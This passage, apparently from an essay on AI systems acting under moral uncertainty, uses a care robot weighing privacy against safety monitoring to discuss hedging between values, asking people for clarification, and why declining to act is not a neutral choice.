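If inspectors compare the robot's choice with each of its stated values, they will find that it violates both, just as a faulty robot's choice might. They could instead check whether the choice depends on the robot's credences, which is the test that exposed the doctor who was fond of Charlotte. A robot that hedges should switch to the camera when its credence that only safety counts rises above 92%. Ecoffet and Lehman mapped their agents' behaviour similarly, by running them with 300 divisions of credence and 300 values of X. This is harder to do with a language model whose credences aren't stored as separate numbers.

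### Asking and declining

Susan had to act immediately, but an AI system often has time to ask. If the care robot's two reward functions are guesses about what the woman wants, her answer can settle which one is right. Asking is usually better than hedging, and OpenAI's instruction to seek clarification suits such cases well. In an earlier version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) already instructed models to ask clarifying questions when an action depended on assumptions about the user's goals.

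Her answer is less decisive if the two functions are theories about what is morally right. She can say that she prefers privacy, but she may be no better than the designers at judging whether her preference should outweigh the risk of a fatal fall. If her preference is decisive, it is because she has the right to choose. Asking both her and her daughter may reveal only that they disagree.

Asking also burdens people, and the burden grows with the number of decisions. People would soon turn off a robot that consulted them about every closed door. When the best compromise is within a point or two of the ideal on every view, a system should often choose it and tell people what it has done, so that they can change the decision. When the compromise is poor, the system should ask first more often.

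An AI system can sometimes avoid the problem by declining to act. If a chatbot refuses to write something that might be harmful, for example, the user can often find help elsewhere. But declining isn't always neutral. If the care robot declines to choose a form of monitoring, the woman goes unmonitored, which is the best option if only privacy counts and the worst if only safety does. In the trolley problem, an agent that declines to intervene does what deontology recommends and lets the trolley hit X people. A designer who programs a system to do nothing whenever its values conflict therefore sides with any value that favours doing nothing.
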